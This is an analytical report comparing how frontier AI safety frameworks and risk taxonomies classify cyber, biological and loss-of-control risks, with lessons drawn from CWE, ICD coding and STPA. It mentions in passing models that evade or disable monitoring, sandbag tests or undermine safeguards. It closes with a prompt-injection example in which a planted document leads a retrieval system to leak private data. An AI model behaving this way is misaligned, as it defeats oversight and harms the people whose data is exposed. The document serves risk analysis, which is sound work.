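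A threshold without a threat model can trigger costly safeguards at the wrong point, and Anthropic decided that its own threshold had done roughly that. A checkpoint that leads to more testing seems a reasonable compromise while the threat model is unfinished. Unfortunately, Anthropic's current policy no longer has such a checkpoint for replication.

### Cyberattack, compared by label

Judged by labels alone, the risk lists from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all cover cyberattacks, but Anthropic's doesn't. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy is about hacking.

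That gap is only partly real. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate compliance framework, written to meet a California law. Anthropic (2026) also proposed legal obligations on developers for four categories of risk, including offensive cyber operations. Anthropic reserves its scaling policy for only the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

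Part of the gap is real, though. The scaling policy requires regular risk reports that analyse at least the threats in its table. Cyberattack isn't in the table, so the policy doesn't require Anthropic to analyse it in those reports, whatever the company does under its other framework.

OpenAI and Meta both have a risk area called cybersecurity and both use the ratings "High" and "Critical", but they define the ratings differently. For OpenAI, a High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one opens an unprecedented kind of route. Meta rates a model High if deploying it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. It rates a model Critical if continuing to *develop* it could do so, or if deploying it would uniquely enable a scenario and the company can't mitigate the risk.

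OpenAI raises a model from High to Critical mainly because the model can do more, while Meta's decision depends on when the danger arises and whether safeguards can contain it. A very capable model that safeguards could contain might therefore be Critical at OpenAI but only High at Meta. Keyword matching would wrongly treat the shared labels as equivalent, and these are the ratings readers are most likely to compare.

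### Cyberattack, compared by scenario

A comparison by scenario takes the same threat apart into who acts, what the model contributes, what steps follow and who gets hurt.

| Part of the scenario | OpenAI | Meta | What explains the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Malicious users, or the model itself | State and non-state attackers with high or low skill; a model that evades monitoring comes under loss of control | Where each company files the case |
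| Capability | Automating whole operations against reasonably protected targets, or automating the discovery and use of software flaws | Similar abilities, plus automating large-scale scams | Scams are a real difference in coverage |
| Steps | Only a summary | Only a summary | Too little public detail to tell |
| Harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", without figures | Impossible to tell without Meta's figures |

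The clearest real difference between Meta's and OpenAI's lists is in how they treat scams. Meta's third cyber outcome covers fraud through impersonation and similar schemes, so it would include the gang that cloned a bank adviser's voice if the gang operated on a large enough scale. Meta commits to finding out which obstacles currently hold scammers back and testing whether its models could remove them. OpenAI's cybersecurity category covers attacks on computer systems. In 2025, OpenAI also dropped its persuasion category, which might have covered some scams, because it didn't fit the criteria for severe harm. OpenAI says it still investigates misuse of its products, but its framework doesn't make a model's release depend on how well the model could run a scam.

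By contrast, OpenAI and Meta differ on runaway models mostly in where they list the risk. In its cybersecurity row, OpenAI warns that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy might get around the systems that restrict and monitor it. Meta has nearly the same scenario, in which an AI system disables its monitors, but lists it under loss of control. Anyone who compared only the two cybersecurity sections would wrongly conclude that Meta had missed it.

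The largest apparent difference between the companies, that one starts from capabilities and Meta starts from outcomes, is smaller in their tests. Meta can't observe a catastrophe before release either, so it tests the model's capabilities with hacking exercises. If the model scores below 75% in every category of simple exercises, Meta rates it "moderate or lower". If it scores 75% or higher in any category, Meta goes on to test it on realistic company networks and real software.

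The 75% refers to a measure called pass@10, the chance that a model solves an exercise at least once in ten tries. If the tries are independent and the model succeeds on each with probability *p*, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>

A model that succeeds on only 13% of individual tries scores about 75% when one success in ten tries is enough, since 1 − 0.87<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.75. The bar for further testing is therefore lower than it looks. OpenAI's framework also provides for preset test scores that indicate when a model may have crossed a threshold, but it doesn't list them. This difference in openness is unrelated to the choice of unit.

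The unit still matters when defences improve, as they did at the bank. If software companies learned to fix newly discovered flaws within hours, a model that finds such flaws would probably stay in the same category at OpenAI. It might no longer qualify for Google DeepMind's level, which depends on additional expected harm. The two companies would then classify the model differently even if they agreed about every fact.

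Neither OpenAI nor Meta publishes a complete threat scenario. Meta says it is withholding the detailed steps while it decides how to balance transparency and security, and publishing detailed instructions for a cyberattack would be unwise. Reports on individual AI models may be more useful for comparison than the frameworks. For example, the CBRN chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separates threat modelling from the assessment of capability levels.

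### Biological weapons are easier to compare

The frameworks are easier to compare on biological and chemical weapons because all four companies say something about who would get help and what that person could then do.

OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices with a basic relevant technical background who could create known threats. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who could make or obtain *and deploy* weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Meta describes small cells of people with low or moderate skill. Google DeepMind describes actors with low to medium resources.

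These entries mix capability, actor and harm in one sentence, which makes them untidy as categories but useful for comparison, because they show differences that a shared label would hide. Google DeepMind describes the actor by resources, while the others use skill or training, and an amateur with money poses a different threat from an expert without it. Anthropic's wording includes deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's covers only creating it, so a model that helped only with production might reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

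The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for its higher threshold, on novel weapons. A model could look more helpful against an older baseline even if it gave the same answers. These are real disagreements about where to set thresholds, and readers can see them because the entries describe enough of the scenario.

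That is also why cyberattack is harder to compare. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe in some detail what the model can do, but not who would use it. Google DeepMind's single cyber level requires only that the help be sufficient for severe expected harm, without specifying the attacker or the skill.

### OpenAI's own crosswalk

OpenAI had to match its capability categories to a legal list when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The document explains how the company meets its obligations under the EU's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It uses the code's four specified risks, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

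OpenAI doesn't publish a table that matches the two documents, but they share enough wording to reconstruct most of one.

| Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High and Critical | Cyber offence, tiers 2 and 3 | Almost the same wording |
| Biological and chemical, High and Critical | CBRN, tiers 2 and 3 | Almost the same wording |
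| Nuclear and radiological (research only) | CBRN | Covered by the label, but not by the descriptions of the tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Loss of control | Named as a source of the risk, but with different thresholds |
| Long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards (research only) | Loss of control | Not named, though the tiers describe similar abilities |
| Autonomous replication (research only) | Loss of control | Not named; the closest example is acquiring resources against countermeasures |
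| None | Harmful manipulation | No tiers |

(Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could, so that the test underestimates the model.)

The match is close where the legal category and OpenAI's capability cover the same activity, though the wording differs slightly. Tier 2 for cyber offence adds that the model helps "small organizations", an actor absent from the High threshold. Each set of tiers also has a tier 1, which has no equivalent in the Preparedness Framework because OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025.

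Loss of control matches much less well because it is an outcome, and OpenAI's framework has only capabilities and propensities that could lead to it. The governance document therefore groups several of these under one heading, with tiers that combine how well a model carries out long tasks with how well it can deceive people and escape monitoring. The combination makes sense as a description of a dangerous system but can be awkward to apply. For example, a model that matches an expert on long projects but never learns to evade monitoring meets only half of tier 2. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement.

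Manipulation is on the legal list but has no counterpart among OpenAI's published capability tiers. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for influence campaigns, but the EU's code calls for capability tiers for all four specified risks. Google DeepMind has written an exploratory level for manipulation, based on whether a model can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The governance document is a public summary, so OpenAI may have tiers that it hasn't published.

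The crosswalk also doesn't show that the two documents set different thresholds for harm. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance document includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its financial threshold is more than a hundred times lower, yet the upper two cyber tiers describe almost the same capabilities in both documents.

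Both uses of the same line can be defensible if a model becomes able to contribute to a $1 billion attack and a $200 billion attack at about the same point, but the smaller attack seems more likely to become possible first. Tier 1 may cover some of that gap, and OpenAI says it also considers the probability and scale of harm when deciding whether to accept a risk. Still, a reader can't tell from the capability tier which size of harm OpenAI had in mind.

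Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a separate compliance framework, while Google DeepMind apparently doesn't. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports this approach and describes a separate framework as unnecessary. One document per company would make comparison easier. At present, comparing OpenAI with Google DeepMind on manipulation gives different results depending on which of OpenAI's two frameworks is used.

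### A proxy that companies can measure

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended capability thresholds as an indirect but measurable proxy for risk. OpenAI uses the same idea in its criteria, tracking a category only if it can test for capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". This defence depends on companies being able to measure the capability and on the capability being a good guide to the harm, and both are only partly true.

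In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with "the right tools and access", the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI strengthened its protections before the release.

However, two companies could both report that a model has crossed a threshold when one has seen the ability in tests and the other has only been unable to rule it out. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

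The condition about tools and access also limits how well the rating can predict harm. The harm depends on who gets the model, what they connect it to and whether they choose to attack anyone, and none of these factors affects what the model can do.

A list of what the best models can do also misses some damaging attacks. A gang could cause large losses by using a cheap, weaker model, far below the Critical level, to launch many more attacks of a familiar kind.

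The thresholds may still do their intended job, since OpenAI set them to warn of disasters with thousands of casualties. The gang's attacks would fit better under tier 1 of OpenAI's governance framework, which covers help with known methods and gives campaigns against several organisations as an example. A test of ability alone can't show whether reaching the Critical level makes a disaster much more likely.

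Two models with the same cyber rating can pose quite different risks, depending on how they are released. One company might sell closely monitored access to its model, while another lets anyone download a model and remove its safeguards. OpenAI and Meta both adjust their tests for this, for example by retraining a model as an attacker with the files could. Meta also assigns its cyber rating to a particular form of deployment, so the same model could be "moderate or lower" inside an app and "high" as a download. A table that lists only Meta's rating would omit the form of deployment it applies to.

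## How have medicine, software security and accident analysis handled the same problem?

Programmers, doctors and safety engineers also keep lists in which it is easy to confuse causes with consequences. Each field has written down rules for which step in the causal chain an entry should describe.

### Software weaknesses and the data they expose

Software security has two main catalogs. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) records describe flaws in particular products. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the non-profit MITRE, lists more than 900 kinds of mistake that lead to such flaws. Publishers of CVE records are expected to match each flaw to the CWE entry for its root cause, so that developers can see which mistakes to avoid.

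MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* uses an invented sentence to show how to find a vulnerability's root cause. The sentence describes a product with an "insecure direct object reference" that allows an unauthenticated attacker to read sensitive data and run commands as an administrator. The insecure reference (roughly, the program returns any record a user names without checking whether the user is allowed to see it) is the weakness. The unauthenticated attacker is a prerequisite for the attack, and reading the data is its technical impact. The analyst should choose a CWE entry based only on the weakness.

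Analysts have often used CWE-200, "Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor", to record an impact rather than the mistake that caused it. Suppose a program reads past the end of the memory set aside for a message and sends a stranger whatever it finds there, including passwords. An analyst might choose CWE-200 because information got out, but the programmer's mistake was the out-of-bounds read, which has its own entry. According to MITRE's *CWE-200* page, more than 400 entries describe weaknesses that can lead to a loss of confidentiality, so CWE-200 often doesn't help identify the mistake. MITRE now labels CWE-200 "discouraged" for classifying real vulnerabilities and tells analysts to use the entry for the error that caused the disclosure.

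CWE-200 and the narrower entries beneath it are meant for mistakes in handling sensitive information, such as a login page whose error messages reveal which usernames exist, so CWE-200 isn't simply a misplaced harm. MITRE renamed it from "Information Leak" to "Information Exposure" in 2009 and gave it its present name in 2020. That name still describes what happens to the data, which is probably one reason people keep misusing it.

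The misuse affects MITRE's yearly ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses, which combines how often each entry appears in CVE records with the average severity of those vulnerabilities. CWE-200 fell from 7th place to 20th in MITRE's *2021 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2021), after analysts had singled it out for rechecking. MITRE says the rechecking may have affected that ranking, so the fall is poor evidence that programs had become better at protecting sensitive information. CWE-200 then fell to 33rd in MITRE's *2022 CWE Top 25* (2022), was back up to 17th by 2024, and is 20th in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

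Some records can't be corrected because their publishers described only the impact. MITRE's *Supplemental Details* (2022) counts at least 2,507 records from 2020 and 2021 with too little information to identify the weakness. Analysts moved more than 100 records from CWE-200 to a label meaning "no information". This makes the data look less complete, but it is better than guessing the weakness and having other people treat the guess as fact.

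Enforcing the rule takes a lot of work. For the 2025 ranking, MITRE's team used software to flag 9,468 of 39,080 records for review and emailed the 281 organisations that published them. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), the publishers confirmed or corrected only 26% of the flagged records.

The effort seems to be working. Discouraged entries accounted for 5.42% of the matches behind the 2025 ranking, down from 10.19% the year before, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). MITRE also changed how it counted, but found a reduction under the old method too.

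Limiting a list to root causes doesn't prevent double counting. In 2025, MITRE found that one large publisher often listed both a specific mistake and the broader entry above it, so MITRE removed the broader entries. In the 2022 ranking, when one mistake had led to another, MITRE counted both as independent. The company that entered one fraud three times in its risk register made a similar error, although its rows also had different units.

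A written rule does not guarantee agreement either. MITRE reported in 2021 that its own analysts sometimes chose different entries for the same record. Language models can help, and in 2025 MITRE used one to suggest matches. But Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects, warns in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026) that models sometimes infer the weakness from the impact, as inexperienced people do. A model trained on bad matches will also repeat them faster and in greater numbers.

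### OWASP changes a name

OWASP's well-known list of the ten most critical security risks for web applications used to include a similar entry, "Sensitive Data Exposure". OWASP's *A02:2021* (2021) calls this "more of a broad symptom rather than a root cause" and renames it "Cryptographic Failures", meaning missing or badly used encryption.

The new name describes something a developer can fix, but it covers fewer cases. A website with perfect encryption can still expose medical records because it never checks who is requesting them. That case now belongs under "Broken Access Control", where OWASP's 2025 edition also puts CWE-200. Readers can no longer look up a single heading to find out how often applications expose data.

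The causes also still overlap. One of OWASP's examples of a cryptographic failure is a database that encrypts credit card numbers but decrypts them automatically whenever the application retrieves them. An attacker gets the numbers by entering a database command in an input field, which is an injection attack, and injection is a separate entry on the list. Either keeping the numbers encrypted on retrieval or checking the input properly would have protected them.

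OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) keeps the category name "Cryptographic Failures". OWASP acknowledges that its list has mixed symptoms with root causes, as does the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). It now focuses on root causes "whenever possible", and says some overlap between the ten categories is practically unavoidable.

### Two codes for one disease

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), maintained by the World Health Organization (WHO), is a mixed list that hospitals and statistical offices use. In its tenth revision, ICD-10, one chapter groups infections by cause, others cover parts of the body, such as the circulatory system, and another covers symptoms. Tuberculosis of the knee could fit in two chapters because it is both an infection and a joint disease.

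ICD-10 handles this problem by giving some conditions two codes. Solventum's *Daggers, asterisks and other footnotes for ICD-11* explains that a dagger marks the code for the underlying disease and an asterisk marks the code for its manifestation. For tuberculosis of the knee, the dagger code is A18.0 (tuberculosis of bones and joints) and the asterisk code is M01.1 (tuberculous arthritis). Coders may leave out the asterisk code but can't use it alone. A tuberculosis programme can count patients by the dagger code and a joint clinic by the asterisk code. A patient would be counted twice only if someone added the two counts.

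The United States instead put some of these combinations into single codes. That saves the coder a step, but the list can grow quickly. Covering every combination of 20 infections and 10 body parts would take 200 combined codes, compared with 30 separate ones.

The eleventh revision, ICD-11, makes combining codes a general method. A *stem code* can stand alone, while an *extension code* adds a detail such as the body part or the severity. Coders can also join several stem codes, for instance one for an ulcer and one for the bleeding it causes. This makes consistency harder, because one hospital may record the bleeding while another records only the ulcer. The database behind ICD-11 also allows a disease to have more than one parent category, so skin cancer can appear under both cancers and skin diseases, but it has only one place in the list used for statistics.

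### One death, one underlying cause

Death statistics need a stricter rule, because a single death usually involves several conditions. On WHO's standard certificate, the doctor writes the condition that led directly to death on the top line, and on each line below, the condition that caused the one above it. The doctor lists other contributing conditions in a separate part.

Here is an invented example:

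| Place on the certificate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part 1, line a | Pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) |
| Part 1, line b, which caused a | Broken hip |
| Part 1, line c, which caused b | Fall on the stairs at home |
| Part 2, other contributing conditions | Chronic bronchitis |

WHO defines the underlying cause of death as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death", as quoted by New Zealand's health agency, Te Whatu Ora. If an accident or violence produced the fatal injury, the underlying cause is the circumstances of that accident or violence.

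WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* turns this definition into a procedure, with eight steps for finding the starting point and four for checking whether to modify it. For a certificate with several lines, like this one, the coder begins at the third step and checks whether the entry on the lowest line could have caused everything above it. A fall can break a hip, and a broken hip can lead to a clot, so the fall is the starting point.

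The coder then checks whether another condition obviously caused the fall, and whether the starting point is too vague or too trivial to explain a death. These checks don't change the result. In the last step, the coder also records the broken hip as the main injury. The death appears in the statistics once, as a death caused by a fall.

All three lines in Part 1 are true, and a doctor treating the patient would have cared most about the clot. WHO gives priority to the start of the chain because preventing the fall would have prevented everything after it. Since each death has one underlying cause, the counts for all causes add up to the number of deaths.

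But the main count leaves out the chronic bronchitis, although statisticians can code all the conditions separately. The procedure also depends on what the doctor writes. If the certificate has only "cardiac arrest", the coder has no chain of causes to follow, much like an analyst with a CVE record that describes only an impact.

The rule also takes a lot of work to maintain. WHO's guide has special instructions for many conditions, including HIV, diabetes and deaths after surgery. According to WHO's *Cause of death*, the certificate went more than 50 years without an update before 2016, because changing it requires countries to change their laws and information systems. Software called DORIS can now select the underlying cause automatically, as DHIS2's *ICD-11 COD app user guide* describes, but countries still need people and procedures alongside it. Kenya's procedures for certifying and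 coding deaths refer to both DORIS and a central coding unit (Ministry of Health, 2026).

### Hazards that aren't broken parts

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for anticipating how a system could cause an accident. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas describe it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analyst first lists *losses*, such as deaths or a failed mission, and then the hazards that could lead to them. A *hazard* is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under some worst-case environmental conditions.

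For air traffic, one loss is the death of passengers, and one hazard is that two aircraft are closer than the minimum safe distance. They may pass unharmed, but in the worst case they collide. The analyst next draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and looks for *unsafe control actions*. For example, a controller might tell one aircraft to climb into another's path. Finally, the analyst writes scenarios that explain why this could happen, such as the controller's screen showing an old altitude.

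The handbook warns against confusing hazards with their causes. Brake failure, a hydraulic leak and a distracted operator aren't hazards in STPA, though each might cause one. An analyst who starts with "brake failure" may overlook an accident in which the brakes work but nobody applies them. STPA's definition of a hazard is narrower than the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, where a bare live wire counts as a hazard. It would also exclude "incorrect information", which the medical device standard gives as an example of a hazard.

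In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts number the losses and hazards and note which hazards each unsafe action could lead to, so a hazard with many causes is listed only once. But STPA requires expert time and detailed knowledge of a particular system. It also doesn't estimate probabilities, so it can't rank hazards by expected loss.

### What would carry over to AI

Paired codes would be the easiest of these methods to borrow. An editor of an AI catalog could give each entry one code for the cause and another for the harm without any statistics, and some proposals for AI catalogs resemble this. MITRE's "no information" label would also be useful. The AI Risk Repository's coders had to deal with bare headings such as "Governance - Regulation", and such a label would keep readers from mistaking these for specific risks.

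The rule for choosing an underlying cause would transfer less well to AI. The case of the cloned bank adviser's voice began with a criminal's decision, so it would count as misuse under this rule. So would nearly every other deliberate attack, and the count would not show a developer which capabilities mattered. Under a rule like MITRE's, a weakness in the product would take priority, but the model may have worked exactly as designed. MITRE can choose one link in the chain of events because its readers mainly want to fix software. An AI list may have to be useful to a developer, a bank and a regulator, who can each intervene at a different point.

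WHO's procedure also relies on medical knowledge about which conditions can cause which others, such as that a broken hip can lead to a blood clot. Nobody has comparable evidence about whether a model that persuades volunteers in an experiment could change an election result.

A rule would also need someone to enforce it. MITRE controls the CWE entries and can label one "discouraged", yet most of the records it sent out for review in 2025 got no answer. WHO's member states write its certificate into their own laws. No organisation has similar authority over the AI catalogs written by universities, governments and companies. The closest thing to this is perhaps the European Commission's code of practice, which has developers report the harm, the chain of events and the root cause of a serious incident separately. But the code is voluntary, and its safety chapter, which contains the reporting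 rule, covers only the most advanced general-purpose models.

The lack of records is harder to fix. MITRE had data on 39,080 vulnerabilities from a single year, while the worst outcomes on AI risk lists have few precedents or none. OWASP has a milder form of this problem, because years can pass before testers can reliably detect a new weakness at scale. It therefore chooses eight of its ten entries from data and the other two from a survey of practitioners. A survey can keep a poorly measured danger on the list, but it can't show how often that danger occurs.

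STPA is better suited to severe AI harms because it doesn't need past accidents. For the bank fraud, the loss would be the customers' savings, and the hazard would be that the bank is about to pay out money on an instruction obtained by deception. An unsafe control action would be releasing a large transfer to a new account without calling the customer back. Voice cloning would appear only in a scenario, alongside a human impersonator and a forged letter.

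That analysis works because the bank controls the transfers. An analyst studying the model's developer would define a different system, in which the unsafe action might be giving the criminal access. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it no longer controls who uses the model or what they connect it to, so the analyst has to do a new analysis for each setting where someone might run it.

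## Which ways of separating the units have been proposed, and what does each cost?

Researchers have proposed three main ways to separate the units in AI risk lists. An editor can keep harms and risk sources in two lists, ask the same questions about every entry, or write out the chain of events that leads to each harm. Keeping two lists takes the least work, and writing out the chains takes the most.

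### Two lists

Gipiškis and colleagues criticised the AI Risk Repository for including causes, such as AI system failures, in its Domain Taxonomy. They propose a taxonomy of harms only, with a separate set of dimensions to describe risk sources.

Their taxonomy of harms has two branches. "Negative externalities" come mostly from making and running AI hardware, for example through mining, exploited labour and energy use, but also include inequality and conflict between states. Direct harms come from an AI system's outputs or actions, and fall into four groups:

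- *System and operational harms*: cyberattacks, harms in financial markets, critical infrastructure and transport, and autonomous weapons.
- *Content safety harms*: violence, hate, sexual content, child harm, self-harm and dangerous content, such as information about CBRN weapons.
- *Societal harms*: political usage, economic harm, deception (such as fraud) and manipulation (such as deepfakes).
- *Legal and rights-related harms*: discrimination and bias, privacy, and criminal activities.

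This list is still mixed. Of the 18 most specific labels under direct harms, only about four name a loss: child harm, self-harm, economic harm and discrimination. The others include a hazard that may never be used (autonomous weapons), things people do (deception and crime) and something people could lose (privacy). Gipiškis and colleagues took most of these headings from NIST's list and another taxonomy, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded*, so much of the mixture probably came from those sources.

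The bank fraud, in which a criminal's agent cloned an adviser's voice, fits under deception, manipulation, economic harm and criminal activities. An editor could reduce this kind of overlap by naming the losses, for instance listing deaths and injuries instead of "autonomous weapons".

The five dimensions for risk sources are more consistent. Three of them (intent, entity and stage of emergence) closely resemble the Repository's Causal Taxonomy. A fourth, failure dynamics, is whether one part failed or parts that each worked as intended caused harm together, as trading algorithms did in the brief stock market crash of 2010. The last, technical attributes, is whether the harm comes from something the AI can do or from something it does badly.

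The bank fraud is intentional, involves a human and an AI, happens after deployment and depends on a capability. It is not obvious how to classify its failure dynamics, because the model did what the criminal wanted. It can also be hard to tell a capability from an inadequacy. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of an AI that produces falsehoods, which could show either skill at fiction or a failure to be truthful.

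Like the EU's code of practice, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk and colleagues, uses two lists, with 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources drawn from 86 documents. The separation works well for discrimination, which is a risk, and biased training data, which is a source. It works less well for governance, which Uuk and colleagues list as a risk because AI is hard to govern. Their sources include "rapid development outpacing regulation", which is much the same problem. Races also appear in both lists, as arms races in the description of security risks and as "dangerous development races" among the sources.

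Neither proposal includes a table that links particular sources to particular harms. With 13 risks and 50 sources, an editor would have to consider 650 pairs. Leaving out the links saves that work, but a reader who finds "ability to persuade" in one list and "democracy" in the other has to guess how the first might damage the second.

There is little evidence on whether people can use either scheme consistently. Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts for Uuk and colleagues' review, but the team drew up the two lists from a rapid reading and was still coding the documents more thoroughly when it published them. The team gives no figure for agreement on whether an entry is a risk or a source. Gipiškis and colleagues report no test of agreement for their taxonomies, and they consider it more important for a list to be complete than well organised.

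### The same questions about every risk

A *facet* is one of several independent questions that a coder answers about every entry, just as a bookshop might record each book's subject, binding and language. Ze Shen Chin, who also worked on the catalog by Gipiškis and colleagues, proposes seven facets for AI risks in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. The last column of this table applies them to the bank fraud.

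| Dimension | Question | Possible answers | Bank fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Is it misuse or an accident? | Intentional; unintentional | Intentional |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something harmful or fail at something useful? | Competent; incompetent | Competent |
| Entity | Who or what does the risk come from? | Humans; AI; both | Both |
| Polarity | Does it come from one agent or from interactions between several? | Single-agent; multi-agent | Single-agent |
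| Linearity | Does it follow a direct path or involve feedback and cascades? | Linear; non-linear | Linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay mostly with those directly involved? | Internalized; externalized | Unclear |
| Order | Is it a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect? | First-order; second-order or higher | First-order |

The answers help a risk manager choose safeguards. For intentional risks, for example, Chin suggests that companies check their customers' identities. For non-linear risks, Chin suggests STPA, the accident analysis method that starts from losses and hazards.

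Reach is difficult to code. The customers had no part in the criminal's plan, but they answered the phone and approved the transfers. Chin codes CBRN risk as internalized, but "externalized" seems to fit Chin's own definition better, because an engineered pandemic would kill people who had nothing to do with the attack.

Chin applied the scheme to six catastrophic risks, and 9 of the 42 answers in the summary table are "variable". This answer is meant for dimensions that aren't specifically relevant to a risk, but Chin also uses it for the entity behind cyber offence, apparently because either a human or an AI could carry out the attack. A reader can't tell from the code which meaning applies. For gradual loss of control, the text gives competency and order as variable, while the table has "competent" and "first-order". That may only be an editing slip, but Chin reports no check by a second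 coder, which might have caught it.

None of the seven questions covers what people would lose. Chin notes that state surveillance and CBRN risk have similar dimensions, although a CBRN attack kills people and surveillance takes away their freedom. The scheme separates several kinds of cause well, but it needs another facet for harm before it can replace a mixed list.

The main drawback of facets is the amount of coding they require. Applying Chin's seven questions to all 1,725 risks in the AI Risk Repository would take 12,075 judgments, and twice as many with two coders. If two coders agreed on each question 90% of the time, independently of the other questions, they would agree on all seven for only 48% of the risks (0.9<sup>7</sup>). The editor could at least see which question caused a disagreement, which is harder with a single mixed category. The seven questions also allow 192 combinations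 of answers, too many to use as headings.

### Searching by capability, knowledge, setting and harm

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use a different set of categories. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries that breaks a possible accident into steps and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. Their version for AI, called PRA for AI, starts with four categories:

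- *Capabilities* are the system's abilities to perform tasks.
- *Domain knowledge* is expertise that could enable harm, such as knowledge of biology or software flaws.
- *Affordances* are the inputs, configurations and surroundings that let the system work and affect its environment.
- *Impact domains* are the parts of individual lives, society and the natural world where harm occurs.

We can code the bank fraud with the subcategories in PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*. The capabilities would be "psychosocial navigation" and "multimodal engagement", the domain knowledge "social sciences", the affordance "tool accessibility", and the impact domain "economic & opportunities" for an individual. The criminal doesn't fit any of these four categories. Wisakanto and colleagues instead treat targeted misuse as a "propagation operator", their term for a way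 a risk spreads or changes between steps.

Assessors take one subcategory at a time, imagine it at the highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. This can reveal dangers that aren't on a list of familiar scenarios. But the bank fraud might then come up three times, under voice skills, access to a phone line and loss of money. Wisakanto and colleagues allow such overlap because they want broad coverage.

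Their scoring reports the highest risk level among the scenarios in each group, so listing the same fraud three times doesn't raise the result. The disadvantage is that ten separate moderate risks get the same score as one.

The units are less clear at the most detailed level of the taxonomy. The paper distinguishes a hazard, such as a critical failure of the power grid, from the harm that prolonged outages cause. But the project's website defines the same level as "individual potential harms or vulnerabilities", which again combines two kinds of unit.

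The published taxonomy also produces 540 combinations for each capability, from 5 areas of knowledge, 6 affordances and 18 impact domains. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend collecting known and imagined threats for interactions between three or more items, since nobody could work through them all. They offer shorter versions of the assessment, but warn that a thorough one can take too many resources for an urgent decision or a small organisation.

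Experts from high-risk industries reviewed the framework. They liked how it breaks scenarios into steps and asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start an assessment. The paper describes the assessment spreadsheet as an early version in initial user testing, and reports no measure of agreement between assessors. PRA for AI lists a detailed case study among its upcoming additions.

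### Chains from hazard to harm

Facets describe a risk but not how it unfolds. Chin therefore adds a *pathway model* for each of the six risks, with a hazard, an event and a consequence.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Model with CBRN capabilities | Release of a CBRN agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | Model with offensive cyber capabilities | Cyberattack | Damaged infrastructure, disrupted supply chains or international conflict |
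| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | The AI builds weapons | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental | Energy-intensive data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical | Unstable relations between states | Any trigger | International conflict and war |

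In the cyber pathway, a developer builds and releases a model that is good at hacking. Chin calls this model the hazard because people can use its skill to defend a network or attack one. A malicious actor then uses the model in an attack that might shut down critical infrastructure. Each step allows a different safeguard. The developer can limit the model's skill, defenders can strengthen their networks, and others can limit the damage after an attack succeeds.

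The consequence column is fairly consistent, since nearly every entry is a loss, but the hazard column mixes capabilities with buildings and a political situation. Chin acknowledges that separating hazards from other risk sources is partly subjective, and that the environmental pathway describes a continuous process with no single triggering event. This design therefore separates harms from what comes before them better than it separates different kinds of source.

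Wisakanto and colleagues divide the chain more finely. In one of their examples, an AI system answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Its ability to take in outside documents is the *source aspect*. This creates a hazard, because an attacker could add a document with hidden instructions. In the *intermediate step*, the system stores the document. The risk then propagates when the system retrieves the document during ordinary work and follows the instructions. A second hazard occurs at the end of the chain, when the system forwards private data to an outsider. The *terminal aspect* is the privacy of the people whose data was forwarded.

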